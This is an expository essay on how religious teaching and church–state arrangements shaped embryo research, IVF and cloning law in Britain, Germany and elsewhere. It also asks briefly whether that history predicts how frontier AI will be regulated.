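# How religion shaped the regulation of embryo research, IVF and cloning, and what that predicts for AI law

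## Embryo technologies, church–state arrangements and Christian teaching

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), embryo research and cloning all involve human embryos outside the body. Governments began to write laws for them in the 1980s, a few years after the first IVF birth, and in many countries churches and other religious bodies helped write them. Some countries license scientists to experiment on embryos, others make it punishable by prison, and in at least one the rules depend mainly on who funds the research.

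The differences between embryo research law in Britain, Germany and the United States are hard to explain by Christian heritage alone. All three countries have a Protestant or mixed Protestant and Catholic past, and all three had strong biomedical research when the question of regulation came up. In 1990 the British Parliament set up a public authority to license embryo research. In December of the same year the German parliament made it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose other than the embryo's preservation. The US Congress did neither. From 1980 the United States had no board that could approve federal grants for IVF research, so the government funded none, and in the mid-1990s Congress barred the main federal funder of medical research from supporting work that destroys embryos. Private laboratories carried on with almost no national regulation. In most other countries the rules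 covered all research, whoever funded it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Embryo and Fetus*, which describes the law as of 2003.

### IVF, stem cells and the two kinds of cloning

In IVF, a doctor gives a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then removes the eggs, and a laboratory combines them with sperm in a dish. The fertilised eggs divide for a few days, and the doctor then transfers one or more of the embryos to the womb. The American researchers John Rock and Miriam Menkin had some success in fertilising human eggs in the laboratory in 1944. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978 through the work of the physiologist Robert Edwards and the obstetrician Patrick Steptoe.

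Any single embryo may fail, so clinics usually make more than they transfer and freeze or discard the rest. Most later disputes were over these surplus embryos. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On the Ethical Realities of Reproductive Technologies*, a resolution of June 2024, cites estimates of 1 million to 1.5 million frozen embryos in the United States. Whether a surplus arises depends partly on the law. The German Ethics Council's *Embryo donation, embryo adoption and parental responsibility* explains that German legislators tried to prevent one by allowing doctors to fertilise only as many eggs as they intend to transfer in one treatment cycle, and to transfer at most three embryos.

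Embryo research mainly served fertility treatment until 1998, when American scientists obtained the first lines of human embryonic stem cells. About five days after fertilisation, an embryo is a hollow ball of a hundred or so cells, with a small clump inside that would go on to form the body. The scientists removed this clump, which destroys the embryo, and kept its cells alive and dividing in the laboratory. Such cells can grow into any tissue, so they might one day repair a damaged heart or pancreas. Patients with common diseases now had something to gain from embryo research, as infertile couples already did.

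A year earlier, in February 1997, scientists in Scotland had announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's genes, from an egg and fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder. The egg then divided as if a sperm had fertilised it, and the embryo carried the genes of the sheep that supplied the udder cell. Transferring a human embryo made this way to a womb in order to bring a child to birth is called reproductive cloning. Keeping it in the laboratory, for study or as a source of stem cells that match a patient, is called research cloning, though many scientists call it therapeutic cloning. The laboratory work is the same until someone decides what to do with the embryo, so a legislature that wants to forbid cloned babies but allow cloned cells has to regulate that decision.

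### Four church–state arrangements

A religious body's legal standing partly determines how it can press its view of these techniques. A church–state arrangement is the legal relation between a state and religious bodies, and four kinds matter here.

England has an established church, with the monarch as its supreme governor and 26 of its bishops in the House of Lords. Germany's constitution rules out a state church, but the state formally cooperates with the large churches, giving them the status of public corporations and collecting a tax from their members on their behalf. The United States separates church and state. The First Amendment bars Congress from establishing a religion, and churches, like other groups, influence lawmakers through their members' votes, lobbying and lawsuits. Israel makes religious law part of state law by giving rabbinical courts authority over the marriages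 and divorces of its Jewish citizens.

These are ideal types, and real countries mix them. Westminster's embryo law applies in Wales and Northern Ireland, neither of which has had an established church for a century or more. American churches run hospitals that take public money. Costa Rica's constitution makes Catholicism the state religion, and the country banned IVF, but it also accepts the authority of an international human rights court. That court ruled against the ban in 2012, as the Russian legal scholar Valentina Lapaeva recounts in *Status of Human Embryo in vitro as Ethical and Legal Issue* (2023). The judges held that an embryo does not count as a person under the American Convention on Human Rights until it implants in the womb. An official church can therefore still lose on embryo law when the state has also accepted the authority of an international court.

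A church–state arrangement affects how a religious body reaches lawmakers but does not determine what it asks for. Christians have asked for quite different things on embryos.

### Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox teaching

The Roman Catholic Church has the most detailed position, and a central office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, that can state it for the whole church. The Congregation did so in its *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in its Origin* (1987), better known by its Latin title, *Donum Vitae*. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, signed the document, and Pope John Paul II approved it. *Donum Vitae* contains two separate arguments against IVF.

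One of the Congregation's arguments was that a new human life with its own genetic programme begins when egg and sperm fuse, and that everyone owes it the respect due to a person from that moment. The Congregation therefore condemned all research that harms embryos, the creation of embryos for research, and the freezing of embryos. Its reasoning is more cautious than critics often acknowledge, because it conceded that no experiment can detect a soul and that the Church had not committed itself to a philosophical statement on the matter. The Congregation asked how a human individual could fail to be a human person, and concluded that the embryo must be *treated* as one.

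The other argument is about sex and marriage, and doesn't depend on the loss of embryos. The Congregation held that sex between spouses has two meanings, the union of the couple and the begetting of children, and that nobody may deliberately separate them. IVF separates them by producing a child without sex, just as contraception does by preventing conception during sex. The Congregation therefore rejected even what it called the "simple case", in which a married couple use their own eggs and sperm and no embryo is lost. It also objected that conception in a laboratory gives doctors a kind of dominion over the child's origin, but added that parents must welcome a child conceived in this way as a gift.

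The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith also asked legislators to set criminal penalties for deliberate violations of the unborn child's rights and to ban embryo banks, surrogate motherhood and experiments on embryos. It argued that self-regulation by researchers could not be enough. It accepted that civil law must sometimes tolerate a wrong where a ban would do greater harm, but it did not extend this exception to violations of the right to life. Twenty-one years later, *Dignitas Personae* (2008) updated the Congregation's instruction and reaffirmed that every human being has the dignity of a person from conception.

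Protestant churches have no equivalent office, and many leave much to the individual believer. Lapaeva reports a range of Protestant views on when protected human life begins: at implantation, at 14 days, after the first three months of pregnancy, or when the fetus could survive outside the womb. The Church of England is itself divided. According to the Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments*, the Church's governing assembly, the General Synod, affirmed the sanctity of the embryo in July 2003 and also recognised that Christians disagree about the morality of research. The Institute campaigns against such research, so it had little reason to exaggerate the disagreement. In January 2025 a contributor to the Church Times was still urging Christians to re-examine what the embryo's "special status" means.

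The Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, are at the strict end. Their 2024 resolution supports protecting every human being from fertilisation onwards and calls on government to restrain actions inconsistent with the dignity of frozen embryos. Catholic News Agency's *Southern Baptist Convention approves resolution opposing IVF* reports that the resolution is not binding. The headline goes a little further than the resolution itself, in which delegates asked couples to use only techniques that respect the embryo's right to life, "especially in the number of embryos generated", and commended couples who had done so. A married couple who made one embryo at a time and transferred each of them could satisfy that resolution but not *Donum Vitae*.

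The Orthodox churches govern themselves separately, so their statements vary. In 2000 the Russian Orthodox Church declared any attack on human life criminal from the moment of conception, and rejected every form of IVF that involves making, storing and deliberately destroying "spare" embryos. It also rejected donor eggs and sperm, but accepted artificial insemination with the husband's sperm, which Catholic teaching allows only if it assists intercourse rather than replacing it. It condemned cloning human beings but approved cloning isolated cells and tissues, without saying whether this approval covers cells taken from a cloned embryo.

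The Russian position has since loosened, at least in discussion. The head of the Russian Orthodox Church's theological commission, introducing a later draft document on IVF, said that some in the church think IVF is wrong in all circumstances. Others, and the draft itself, would allow it under conditions that include a ban on killing excess embryos. In 2020 the Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople took a similar position on IVF for married couples. Woloschak, an American scientist who writes on Orthodox theology, goes further, arguing that the Orthodox Church has never determined that embryos left in a freezer are "children". Her claim is best read as being about Orthodoxy as a whole, because the Russian text of 2000 recognises human dignity "even in an embryo".

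### Why moral status decides so much

A being has moral status if it is wrong, for that being's own sake, to treat it in certain ways. Most people accept that nobody may kill an innocent person to help others, however many would benefit. If an embryo is a person, taking it apart for stem cells breaks that rule, even if doing so would cure diabetes. The Congregation concluded in 1987 that no objective, "even though noble in itself", could justify experiments on living embryos. It also rejected the popular argument that surplus embryos may be used because they will die anyway. Doctors likewise may not dissect a patient because the patient has only a day to live.

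People who deny that the early embryo is a person can weigh its moral value against the benefits of research. A panel advising the US National Institutes of Health took this approach in 1994. All nineteen members agreed that the early embryo deserves serious moral consideration as a developing form of human life, but that it lacks the moral status of an infant or child. The panel could therefore compromise, recommending that researchers use embryos only as a last resort, in limited numbers and for no more than 14 days, the limit that British law had already set. On this middle view it also makes sense to distinguish surplus embryos from embryos made for research, as Sweden did when it allowed research on surplus embryos but prohibited fertilising eggs for research. The distinction is irrelevant to people who think both kinds of embryo are persons.

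People who accept that status begins at fertilisation still have to say when fertilisation happens. In 1984 the Australian state of Victoria banned research that might damage an embryo. Two years later, according to *Embryo and Fetus*, scientists there proposed to inject a single sperm into an egg and examine the result before the two sets of chromosomes combined. They argued that fertilisation was not complete until then, so for about 22 hours there was no embryo for the law to protect. The review committee could not tell whether the Act allowed this, and in 1987 the legislature amended it to permit such work. Others have put the beginning later, at about two days, when the embryo's own genes take over from the egg's, or at implantation. The Republican senator Orrin Hatch, an opponent of abortion, backed some embryo research, arguing that life begins in the womb, not in a petri dish.

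Non-believers can hold any of these positions. The Congregation itself appealed to genetics and to reason, and an atheist can believe that a fertilised egg is a human individual with a right to life. This makes religious influence hard to measure, because a legislator who votes for a ban may be following a bishop or may simply agree with the argument.

Lapaeva nevertheless sees religion as the main source of the differences between countries. She finds the mildest rules in technologically advanced countries where Buddhism, Islam or Judaism dominates, and the strictest in European states with settled Christian traditions and in states that joined the American Convention. This contrast between civilisations has some support, since Jewish and Islamic jurists place the decisive point in development later than the Vatican does. But it explains much less about the differences within the Christian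 world. Britain, with an established church, had arguably the most permissive embryo policy in the European Union in 2003, while Germany, Austria and Ireland prohibited all research that did not benefit the embryo itself.

O'Leary (2025), in *Catholic bioethics from Pius XI to Pope Francis I*, concludes that the Catholic hierarchy had more success in lobbying politicians for restrictive laws than in persuading its own laity to accept its teaching on birth control and assisted reproduction. If that is right, the number of believers in a country will be a poor guide to its embryo law, and it will matter more which religious leaders had access to which politicians, and by what route.

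### Frontier AI and the two questions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build them. These rules typically require a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing the risks and report serious incidents. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

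Embryo law is a natural place to look for a precedent for AI law. In both fields, a few laboratories moved ahead of the legislatures, the promised benefits were large, and researchers could take their work abroad if the rules at home became too strict. Some legislators in both fields set numerical thresholds, such as days of embryo development or computing operations, because inspectors can check them. Religious bodies have also taken positions on both technologies. But the precedent may not hold, because the embryo dispute is about whether an embryo is a person, and few legislators are asking that about an AI model. They argue mostly about dangers to people and who should answer for them, and parties can usually compromise on those questions more easily than on whether a killing has taken place.

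Two questions remain. The first is how far religion and church–state arrangements explain why countries wrote such different embryo laws, and whether the same pattern predicts their rules for frontier AI. The second is whether moral framing, which presents a regulatory question as one of right and wrong rather than of risk, cost or safety, helped or hindered the creation of enforceable oversight that treated similar cases alike.

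## Britain: an established church and an expert committee

A government committee chaired by a philosopher worked out the main features of Britain's embryo law, and the Church of England's bishops disagreed among themselves about those features. Although Anglican bishops sit in Parliament by right, the church did not write its teaching into the law.

### From "when does life begin?" to a number

The government set up the committee in July 1982. Earlier that month, the Bishop of Rochester had told the House of Lords that IVF added to the "acute moral problems" facing society. Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher and former headmistress, chaired the committee. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, ministers asked her to recommend policies and safeguards, considering the social, ethical and legal implications. The other fifteen members included doctors, lawyers and one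 theologian, Anthony Dyson, an Anglican priest who taught at Manchester. Dyson sat as an individual, and the Church of England had no seat of its own.

The sociologist Franklin, in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reconstructed the committee's work from files she found in a government repository in Lancashire in 2016. They include a tally of letters from the public to ministers, MPs and the committee up to November 1983. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. People who write such letters are not a fair sample of the public, but the committee's members, most of whom favoured embryo research, could see that they would face opposition.

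The committee had already agreed not to settle when life begins, which it regarded as a matter of belief as much as of science, and to ask instead how much protection the law should give an embryo. That choice shaped the rest of its work. The second question allows intermediate answers, so a committee can bargain over it. But skipping the first question is hardly neutral. Someone who thinks an embryo is a person will say that the answer to the first question settles the second, and that a committee that skips the first has already decided against the embryo.

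Warnock privately told her officials that she had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but she accepted a limit because she thought public feeling required one.

The committee spent its entire meeting on 9 November 1983 discussing embryo research. Officials had listed possible cut-off points: five or six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb; eleven or twelve days, when it finishes implanting; or fourteen days. An inspector at the Home Office had suggested twenty days. The officials warned members against a limit based only on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, because better techniques would extend that time.

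Anne McLaren, the committee's leading biologist, gave a different kind of reason. Most cells of the early embryo form the placenta and membranes. The body grows from a small plate of cells called the embryonic disc. About two weeks after fertilisation, a line called the primitive streak appears at one end of the disc. Until then, nobody can tell whether the disc will produce one individual, identical twins or nothing. By then, an embryo in the womb has also finished implanting. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later recalled that the point about individuality persuaded most members that fourteen days was "as good a cut-off point as any".

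An embryo that might divide into twins could still be one living individual until it does, just as a flatworm that can be cut into two flatworms is one flatworm before the cut. The twinning argument therefore works better as a reason for doubt about the early embryo's moral status than as proof that it has none, and members seem to have taken it that way. Croft said they always recognised that people would dispute the line.

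In December 1983 the committee settled on a limit of fourteen days. Warnock explained to Franklin and a colleague in 2008 why it chose a number of days when its reasoning was about a stage of development. Scientists could always argue that another stage mattered more, or that a particular embryo was developing late. Days could be counted on a calendar, and the embryo had to be destroyed on the last one. Inspectors can check a date in a laboratory's records whatever their beliefs about souls. Warnock also expected a breach to be a crime, so researchers had to know exactly where the limit was.

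Warnock therefore cared more that the limit was clear than that anyone could prove it correct. Her stated aim was a policy that was "if not right then at least all right" for as many people as possible. The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* emphasises that she did not accept that the choice was wholly arbitrary. The Trust grew out of the campaign for embryo research, so it is not a neutral source, but the files support its account. The biology narrowed the choice to around the end of the second week, and a clear law required an exact day.

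When the Warnock committee reported in July 1984, seven of its sixteen members had signed dissents on embryo research. Three of them opposed all research that would harm an embryo. One of the three was John Marshall, a Catholic neurologist who had served on the papal commission on birth control in the 1960s. The other four, including Dyson, the committee's Anglican theologian, accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but opposed making embryos for research. So thirteen members supported some embryo research, but only nine supported making embryos for it.

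### The ban that nearly passed

Parliament was much more hostile than the committee. In the Commons debate of November 1984, the Conservative MP Sir Ian Percival spoke of "widespread unease in the country" and said the Townswomen's Guilds wanted a moratorium (Hansard, 1984). Enoch Powell, by then an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill that would have allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. In February 1985 MPs approved it in principle by 238 votes to 66.

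Britain would have banned embryo research if its law had followed the opinion of the House of Commons that winter. Parliamentary procedure prevented the ban. Powell's was a private member's bill, which has only a few hours of debating time unless the government grants more. Kettell and Cairney, in *Taking the Power of Ideas Seriously*, stress that key ministers opposed a ban and used their control of the timetable to delay the bill, calling the matter one of conscience on which the House was deeply divided. In June a Labour MP, Dennis Skinner, used up much of the last available sitting by moving the formal order for a by-election in Wales, and the bill ran out of time.

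Supporters of research used the next five years well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority to show a working system of control before any law required one. A lobbying group called Progress then took MPs to see IVF laboratories and promoted the word "pre-embryo" for the embryo in its first fourteen days, partly to separate the issue from abortion in MPs' minds. Opponents thought the word was a trick, but it did follow the committee's own reasoning, since officials had written of a "pre-embryonic period" before the November 1983 meeting.

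### What the bishops did

The government introduced its own bill in the House of Lords in late 1989, hoping for a calmer start there. Peers and MPs chose between two versions of the central clause, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence. They had a free vote, so their parties did not tell them which to choose.

The most influential churchman in the debate, John Habgood, supported embryo research. He was Archbishop of York, the Church of England's second most senior post, and had earned a doctorate in physiology before he was ordained. He argued that biological processes are gradual, though moralists look for sharp thresholds in them, and that Christians need not believe that a human being comes into existence in an instant, any more than they need to believe in a historical Adam and Eve. On this view, an embryo gains its moral claim on us as it develops. His theological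 argument supported a position very close to the one the Warnock committee had recommended on practical grounds.

Other bishops disagreed, and Franklin lists bishops among the critics who tried to pick apart the 14-day rule between 1984 and 1990. Some of the Anglican criticism was mild. In *What's Wrong with Warnock*, the evangelical theologian Higginson warned readers not to expect a wholly negative response and said he applauded much in the report.

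In February 1990 the Lords voted for licensed research by 234 to 80. Even if all 26 bishops had voted for a ban, the majority would have been more than a hundred. The Commons, where no bishop sits, followed in April by 364 to 193, reversing the balance of five years earlier. The bishops' votes therefore cannot explain the outcome. Habgood's speech may still have mattered, because after it no peer could easily present a vote for research as a vote against the Church. Nobody has measured that effect, and Kettell and Cairney attribute the shift in opinion mainly to the lobbying campaign and the government's tactics.

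The Church's other route to influence was the appointment of clergy to regulatory bodies. Baroness Deech, who chaired the new licensing authority from 1994 to 2002, has recalled that its members included "a bishop, a rabbi and an actress". One of the two bishops she remembers working with there, Richard Holloway, belonged to the Scottish Episcopal Church, which is not established, and the rabbi's seat did not depend on establishment either. British governments tend to appoint a cleric or two to ethics bodies. That custom probably comes partly from having a state church, but while it gives the Church of England a say in decisions, it does not let the Church block them.

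### The Act and its licensing authority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to issue and withdraw licences and inspect laboratories. The law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA, and lets anyone with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in the work. Each research project needs its own licence and must serve one of the purposes listed in the law, which in 1990 mostly concerned infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. The same rules cover public and private laboratories.

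No licence can authorise anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. Because observers can disagree about when that happens, Parliament specified that the streak is legally taken to have appeared by the end of fourteen days at the latest, not counting any time the embryo was frozen. The law thus adopted Warnock's preference for a fixed number of days, but the limit applies earlier if the streak appears sooner. The maximum penalty for breaking it is ten years in prison.

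### Cloning in the courts

Embryonic stem cells and the cloning of Dolly the sheep opened up research that the 1990 list of permitted purposes did not cover. In 2001 the government added research into serious disease and its treatment through regulations, which Parliament can approve or reject but not amend. The Commons had approved them by 366 to 174 in December 2000, and in January the Lords voted 212 to 92 against delaying them. In return, the Lords got a select committee to examine the issue afterwards, chaired by the Anglican Bishop of Oxford, Richard Harries. In 2002 his committee supported research cloning under strict regulation, so a bishop with real influence over embryo policy used it to endorse a liberal law that was already in force.

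Bruno Quintavalle went to court for the ProLife Alliance, a small anti-abortion party that opposed cloning, to argue that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. The Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", and cloned embryos are made without fertilisation. Winning would have left cloning unregulated, but it would also have forced the government to ask Parliament for a new law, which opponents could try to turn into a ban.

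The High Court agreed with Quintavalle in November 2001. Within three weeks Parliament had passed an emergency Act that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. The Court of Appeal then reversed the ruling, and in 2003 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation because in 1990 it knew of no other way to make one. He concluded that it would not have left out an embryo that differed only in how it was made. The HFEA licensed research cloning for the first time in 2004.

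In a second case, Josephine Quintavalle, who ran the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, challenged the HFEA's decision to let a couple select an embryo whose tissue would match that of their sick son. The Law Lords ruled against her in 2005, holding that Parliament had left such choices to the HFEA within the limits of the Act. In effect, the ruling let the HFEA's appointed members decide a moral question that Parliament had never debated.

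### The votes of 2008 and 2015

Parliament did debate it in 2008, when the government revised the Act. The new bill let scientists put a human nucleus into an animal egg, to make embryos for stem cells without using scarce human eggs. It also allowed "saviour siblings", children chosen as embryos to donate tissue to a sick brother or sister, and removed a duty on clinics to consider a child's need for a father. Catholic bishops attacked the bill from the pulpit at Easter, and after several Catholic ministers objected, Gordon Brown gave Labour MPs a free vote on the most disputed clauses. MPs still rejected a ban on hybrid embryos by 336 to 176 and a ban on saviour siblings by 342 to 163, and passed the whole bill by 355 to 129. Kettell and Cairney attribute the opponents' weakness to secularisation, a fragmented anti-abortion movement and the smaller number of Conservative MPs.

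Research on hybrid embryos produced very little. In a 2024 speech, *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson called them a scientific dead end and admitted that they had not justified the time Parliament spent on them. Opponents who had accused scientists of overselling the technique were right on that point.

Mitochondrial donation did better. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own, and faults in those genes can cause fatal disease in a woman's children. Doctors can move the nuclear genes from the mother's egg or embryo into one from a donor with healthy mitochondria. The child has a small amount of DNA from a third person, and a daughter can pass it on. The Catholic bishops opposed the regulations that would allow this, and the Church of England's adviser on medical ethics asked for more research first. In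 February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. Ten years later the clinic in Newcastle reported its first eight births.

### Is the line arbitrary, or too generous?

Those who believe that an embryo is a person from fertilisation think that the 14-day rule concedes everything that matters. They see a rule that requires scientists to destroy each embryo by a fixed date as the opposite of protection. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, used the law's own language against it, pointing out that respect for the embryo's "special status" remains the stated basis of the legislation. It is fair to ask what that status means if researchers may make embryos in order to use them up.

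Critics on the other side charge that the line was never a moral one. In 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for close to fourteen days, so the rule did not restrict any work scientists could then do. The ethicist Anna Smajdor, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), suggests that it may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept", since researchers began to ask for a change once they could reach the limit. Croft came close to conceding this when she said that fourteen days "isn't really a justifiable position intellectually".

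Franklin argues that a workable law never needed such a justification. On her account, enough people agreed that research should go on for the public good, within a clear limit enforced by Parliament. McLaren's embryology gave them a story in which fourteen days made sense, and the agreement only had to feel "alright enough". Franklin sees the biology as the weak point in the long run, because it encouraged people to think that nature, rather than a committee, had chosen the line. She suggests that if Parliament moves the limit, it need not find a new landmark in the embryo to justify the new number.

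Franklin's account is better at explaining why the rule lasted than how it became law. The vote of February 1985, seven months after Warnock reported, shows no consensus. The consensus formed afterwards, while the government kept a ban from becoming law and researchers regulated themselves. Franklin's account also does not answer Smajdor's valid point that, for most of the rule's existence, nobody had tested it.

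### Twenty-eight days, thirty days, or no change

Scientists can now grow embryos up to the legal limit of fourteen days, when laboratories must destroy them. In November 2024 the HFEA's board decided to recommend extending the limit to 28 days. A laboratory that wanted to go past fourteen days would have to justify the length of each project to a licence committee. The board hopes that research on the third and fourth weeks will help explain miscarriage and congenital disease. According to Thompson, it also argued that the embryo's special status, which Warnock's committee had used to justify a limit, is a reason to learn as much as possible from each embryo used in research.

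The Church has become a defender of the 14-day limit. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Bishop of Chelmsford, who had three children after years of fertility treatment, accepted that research between 14 and 28 days might bring medical benefits. She still wanted to keep the limit because individuation and identity matter to moral status (Hansard, 2026). Her moral reason rests on McLaren's biological argument, which Croft recalled as what persuaded the committee. Deech, who opened the debate, wanted ministers to have the power to extend the limit by regulations.

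Most speakers were more worried about clinics than about embryos. The HFEA can suspend or remove a licence but cannot impose a fine. It says in its briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), that a fine would often be fairer, because closing a clinic harms patients in the middle of treatment. It had no power over Apricity, an online fertility company that shut down abruptly around the end of 2024, because the Act covers only licensed premises. Lord Winston, an IVF pioneer, said the authority was no longer fit for purpose. He recalled inspectors praising his laboratory one year and condemning it the next, though nothing had changed. His view is partial because the HFEA regulated his work, but a clear limit on how many days embryos can be studied does not prevent inconsistent inspections.

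The government has neither accepted nor rejected the 28-day proposal. Baroness Blake, replying for ministers in June, said there was no time to reform the Act in the current session of Parliament and that they were considering the options. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, recommended a maximum of 30 days after reviewing the rule for more than a year. That would be long enough for scientists to study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. As under the HFEA's plan, each project would have its own shorter limit, enforceable as a condition of its licence. Either change would need an Act of Parliament, and the limit stays at fourteen days until one is passed.

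## Germany and France: bans based on human dignity

The German parliament used a criminal statute to answer the question of when life begins, which the Warnock committee had avoided. Under the statute, an embryo exists from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. The Catholic Church taught almost the same thing, but German politicians defended the rule by citing their constitution. Although the French state recognises no church, France adopted a similar ban four years later, then abandoned it.

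### Dignity as a legal principle

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, makes human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to respect and protect it. The drafters were responding to the crimes of the Nazi state. Lawyers usually explain dignity with a formula that goes back to Kant: nobody may treat a person merely as an object or a means to someone else's end.

On the prevailing view, nobody may weigh dignity against anything, and parliament cannot remove its protection by amending the constitution. By contrast, parliament may limit the right to life in Article 2 by statute, as it does when it lets police shoot a hostage-taker. When rights such as life and the freedom of research in Article 5 conflict, judges and legislators can weigh one against the other.

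The legal argument about embryos is therefore over whether the article on dignity covers them, or only the article on the right to life. If an embryo in a laboratory has only a right to life, parliament could allow research on some embryos for a large enough medical benefit, but if it has dignity, no benefit could justify the research. A minority of constitutional lawyers think the protection should grow stronger as the embryo develops, which is close to the British position.

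In 1975 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks. It held that dignity and the right to life protect the unborn from at least the fourteenth day after conception, the limit that Warnock's committee later chose for embryo research. Robertson (2004), in *Reproductive Technology in Germany and the United States*, points out that neither this ruling nor a second abortion ruling in 1993 decided the status of embryos outside the womb.

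### From a church report to a criminal statute

Germany's first IVF baby was born in 1982. The Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), the federation of the main Protestant churches, soon took a position on the technique. Its report, printed in 1985 (Banchoff's 2008 *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States* dates it to 1984), held that an embryo at the first cell division already has the same ethical quality as a fetus early in pregnancy.

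The court had ruled in 1975 that a fetus has dignity. If an embryo in a dish has the same moral quality as a fetus, as the church claimed, then it has dignity too, and no research aim can justify destroying it. The church's claim supplied a step that the judges had left out, and the rest of the argument does not require a belief in God.

The ministries of justice and research had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice. Its chairman, Ernst Benda, was a Christian Democrat who had been president of the Constitutional Court when it issued the abortion ruling. In November 1985 the Benda group proposed criminal penalties for making embryos for research but would have allowed some experiments on embryos left over from IVF. Four members of Warnock's committee, including its Anglican theologian, had taken much the same view a year earlier.

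The government's bill became stricter over the next four years. Rothmayr (2006) describes pressure from several sides in *Explaining Restrictive ART Policies in Switzerland and Germany*. Officials from the federal government and the states (*Länder*) recommended more prohibitions than the first draft contained. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Max Planck Society argued for allowing some research up to the fourteenth day, but public hostility pushed them to declare a moratorium in 1988.

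In November 1989 the Catholic bishops and the EKD published *God Is a Friend of Life*, a joint declaration that Banchoff calls the first of its kind. The churches argued that dignity forbids using human life "simply as a means to an end", however great the goals of research. This matched the constitutional lawyers' formula almost word for word, so a legislator could repeat the argument without mentioning the churches.

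The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the Embryo Protection Act on 24 October 1990, and it took effect in January 1991. The Act sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for fertilising an egg for any purpose other than starting a pregnancy in the woman it came from, or for using an embryo for any purpose that does not serve its preservation. It also bans cloning, egg donation and inherited genetic changes. Any cell that could still develop into a whole individual counts as an embryo. The German ban covers private as well as public laboratories (Becker, Colecchi and colleagues, 2008, *Religion and Public Policy*).

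One speech in that day's debate shows how a religious conviction became a constitutional argument. Heinrich Seesing, speaking for the Christian Democrats, said he rejected all these reproductive techniques for reasons of conscience, which his religion had of course shaped, but could not demand the same of other people, least of all women who longed for a child. He then defended the ban on embryo research on the basis of Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Plenarprotokoll 11/230* (1990).

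Bittner, a paediatrician from the former East German communist party, was not persuaded. The dignity that the bill gave to the early embryo seemed to her to come from a Christian view of the world, and she asked how this fitted a constitutional state that is supposed to identify with no such view. One answer is that a rule with a religious origin is not a religious rule if non-believers can accept the reasons for it. But her objection still had force because, although everyone in the chamber accepted human dignity, they disagreed about who has it. The Constitutional Court had not ruled on laboratory embryos, and parliament adopted the churches' answer to that question.

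### Why the left wanted a stricter law

The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats passed the Act alone. The Social Democrats and Greens shared the churches' aim of stopping embryo research, but refused to support the bill because they thought it too lax. Banchoff writes that majorities of Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens supported the Act, but the record of the vote contradicts this.

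The Social Democrat Herta Däubler-Gmelin objected that the bill allowed clinics to freeze embryos and use donated sperm. The bill also let doctors select sperm by sex so that a couple could avoid having a son with Duchenne muscular dystrophy or a similarly serious inherited disease. She called this exception a first legal step towards positive eugenics. She also thought criminal law too crude for the task and wanted to combine it with medical, professional and civil law. The federal parliament had no general power over reproductive medicine until it amended the constitution in 1994, which is one reason Germany ended up with a list of crimes rather than a licensing authority like Britain's.

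The Greens went further and demanded an end to IVF itself. Their speaker, Schmidt, a deputy from Hamburg, compared the muscular dystrophy clause with the Nazi sterilisation law of 1933. She said no German statute since 1945 had named a disability as grounds for selection. Yet she rejected the churches' premise, and complained that the Act would lead people to see the embryo as a legal subject in its own right. Her party's motion, *Entschließungsantrag* (Schmidt, 1990), began from women's freedom to decide whether to have children. The Greens and the bishops wanted the same experiments stopped, the bishops because they thought the embryo was already someone, and the Greens because they feared what doctors would do to women and disabled people.

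Scholars give different weight to the causes of Germany's restrictions. Robertson reports that they are usually explained as a reaction to Nazism combined with deep religious roots, and adds the Greens' and feminists' fear of technology. Rothmayr thinks the left did more than the churches to push the government towards restriction. Banchoff stresses the Nazi past and warns against making too much of church support, since far fewer people practise a religion in Germany than in the United States. He still thinks the churches' semi-official status gave their views some authority.

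A Nazi past was not necessary for a strict law, since Switzerland passed one without having had a Nazi government or comparable medical crimes. In 1992 some 74 per cent of Swiss voters approved a constitutional article limiting reproductive technology. The law that followed banned egg donation, the genetic testing of embryos and the making of embryos for research. As in Germany, religious conservatives and a left that distrusted biotechnology both supported the restrictions.

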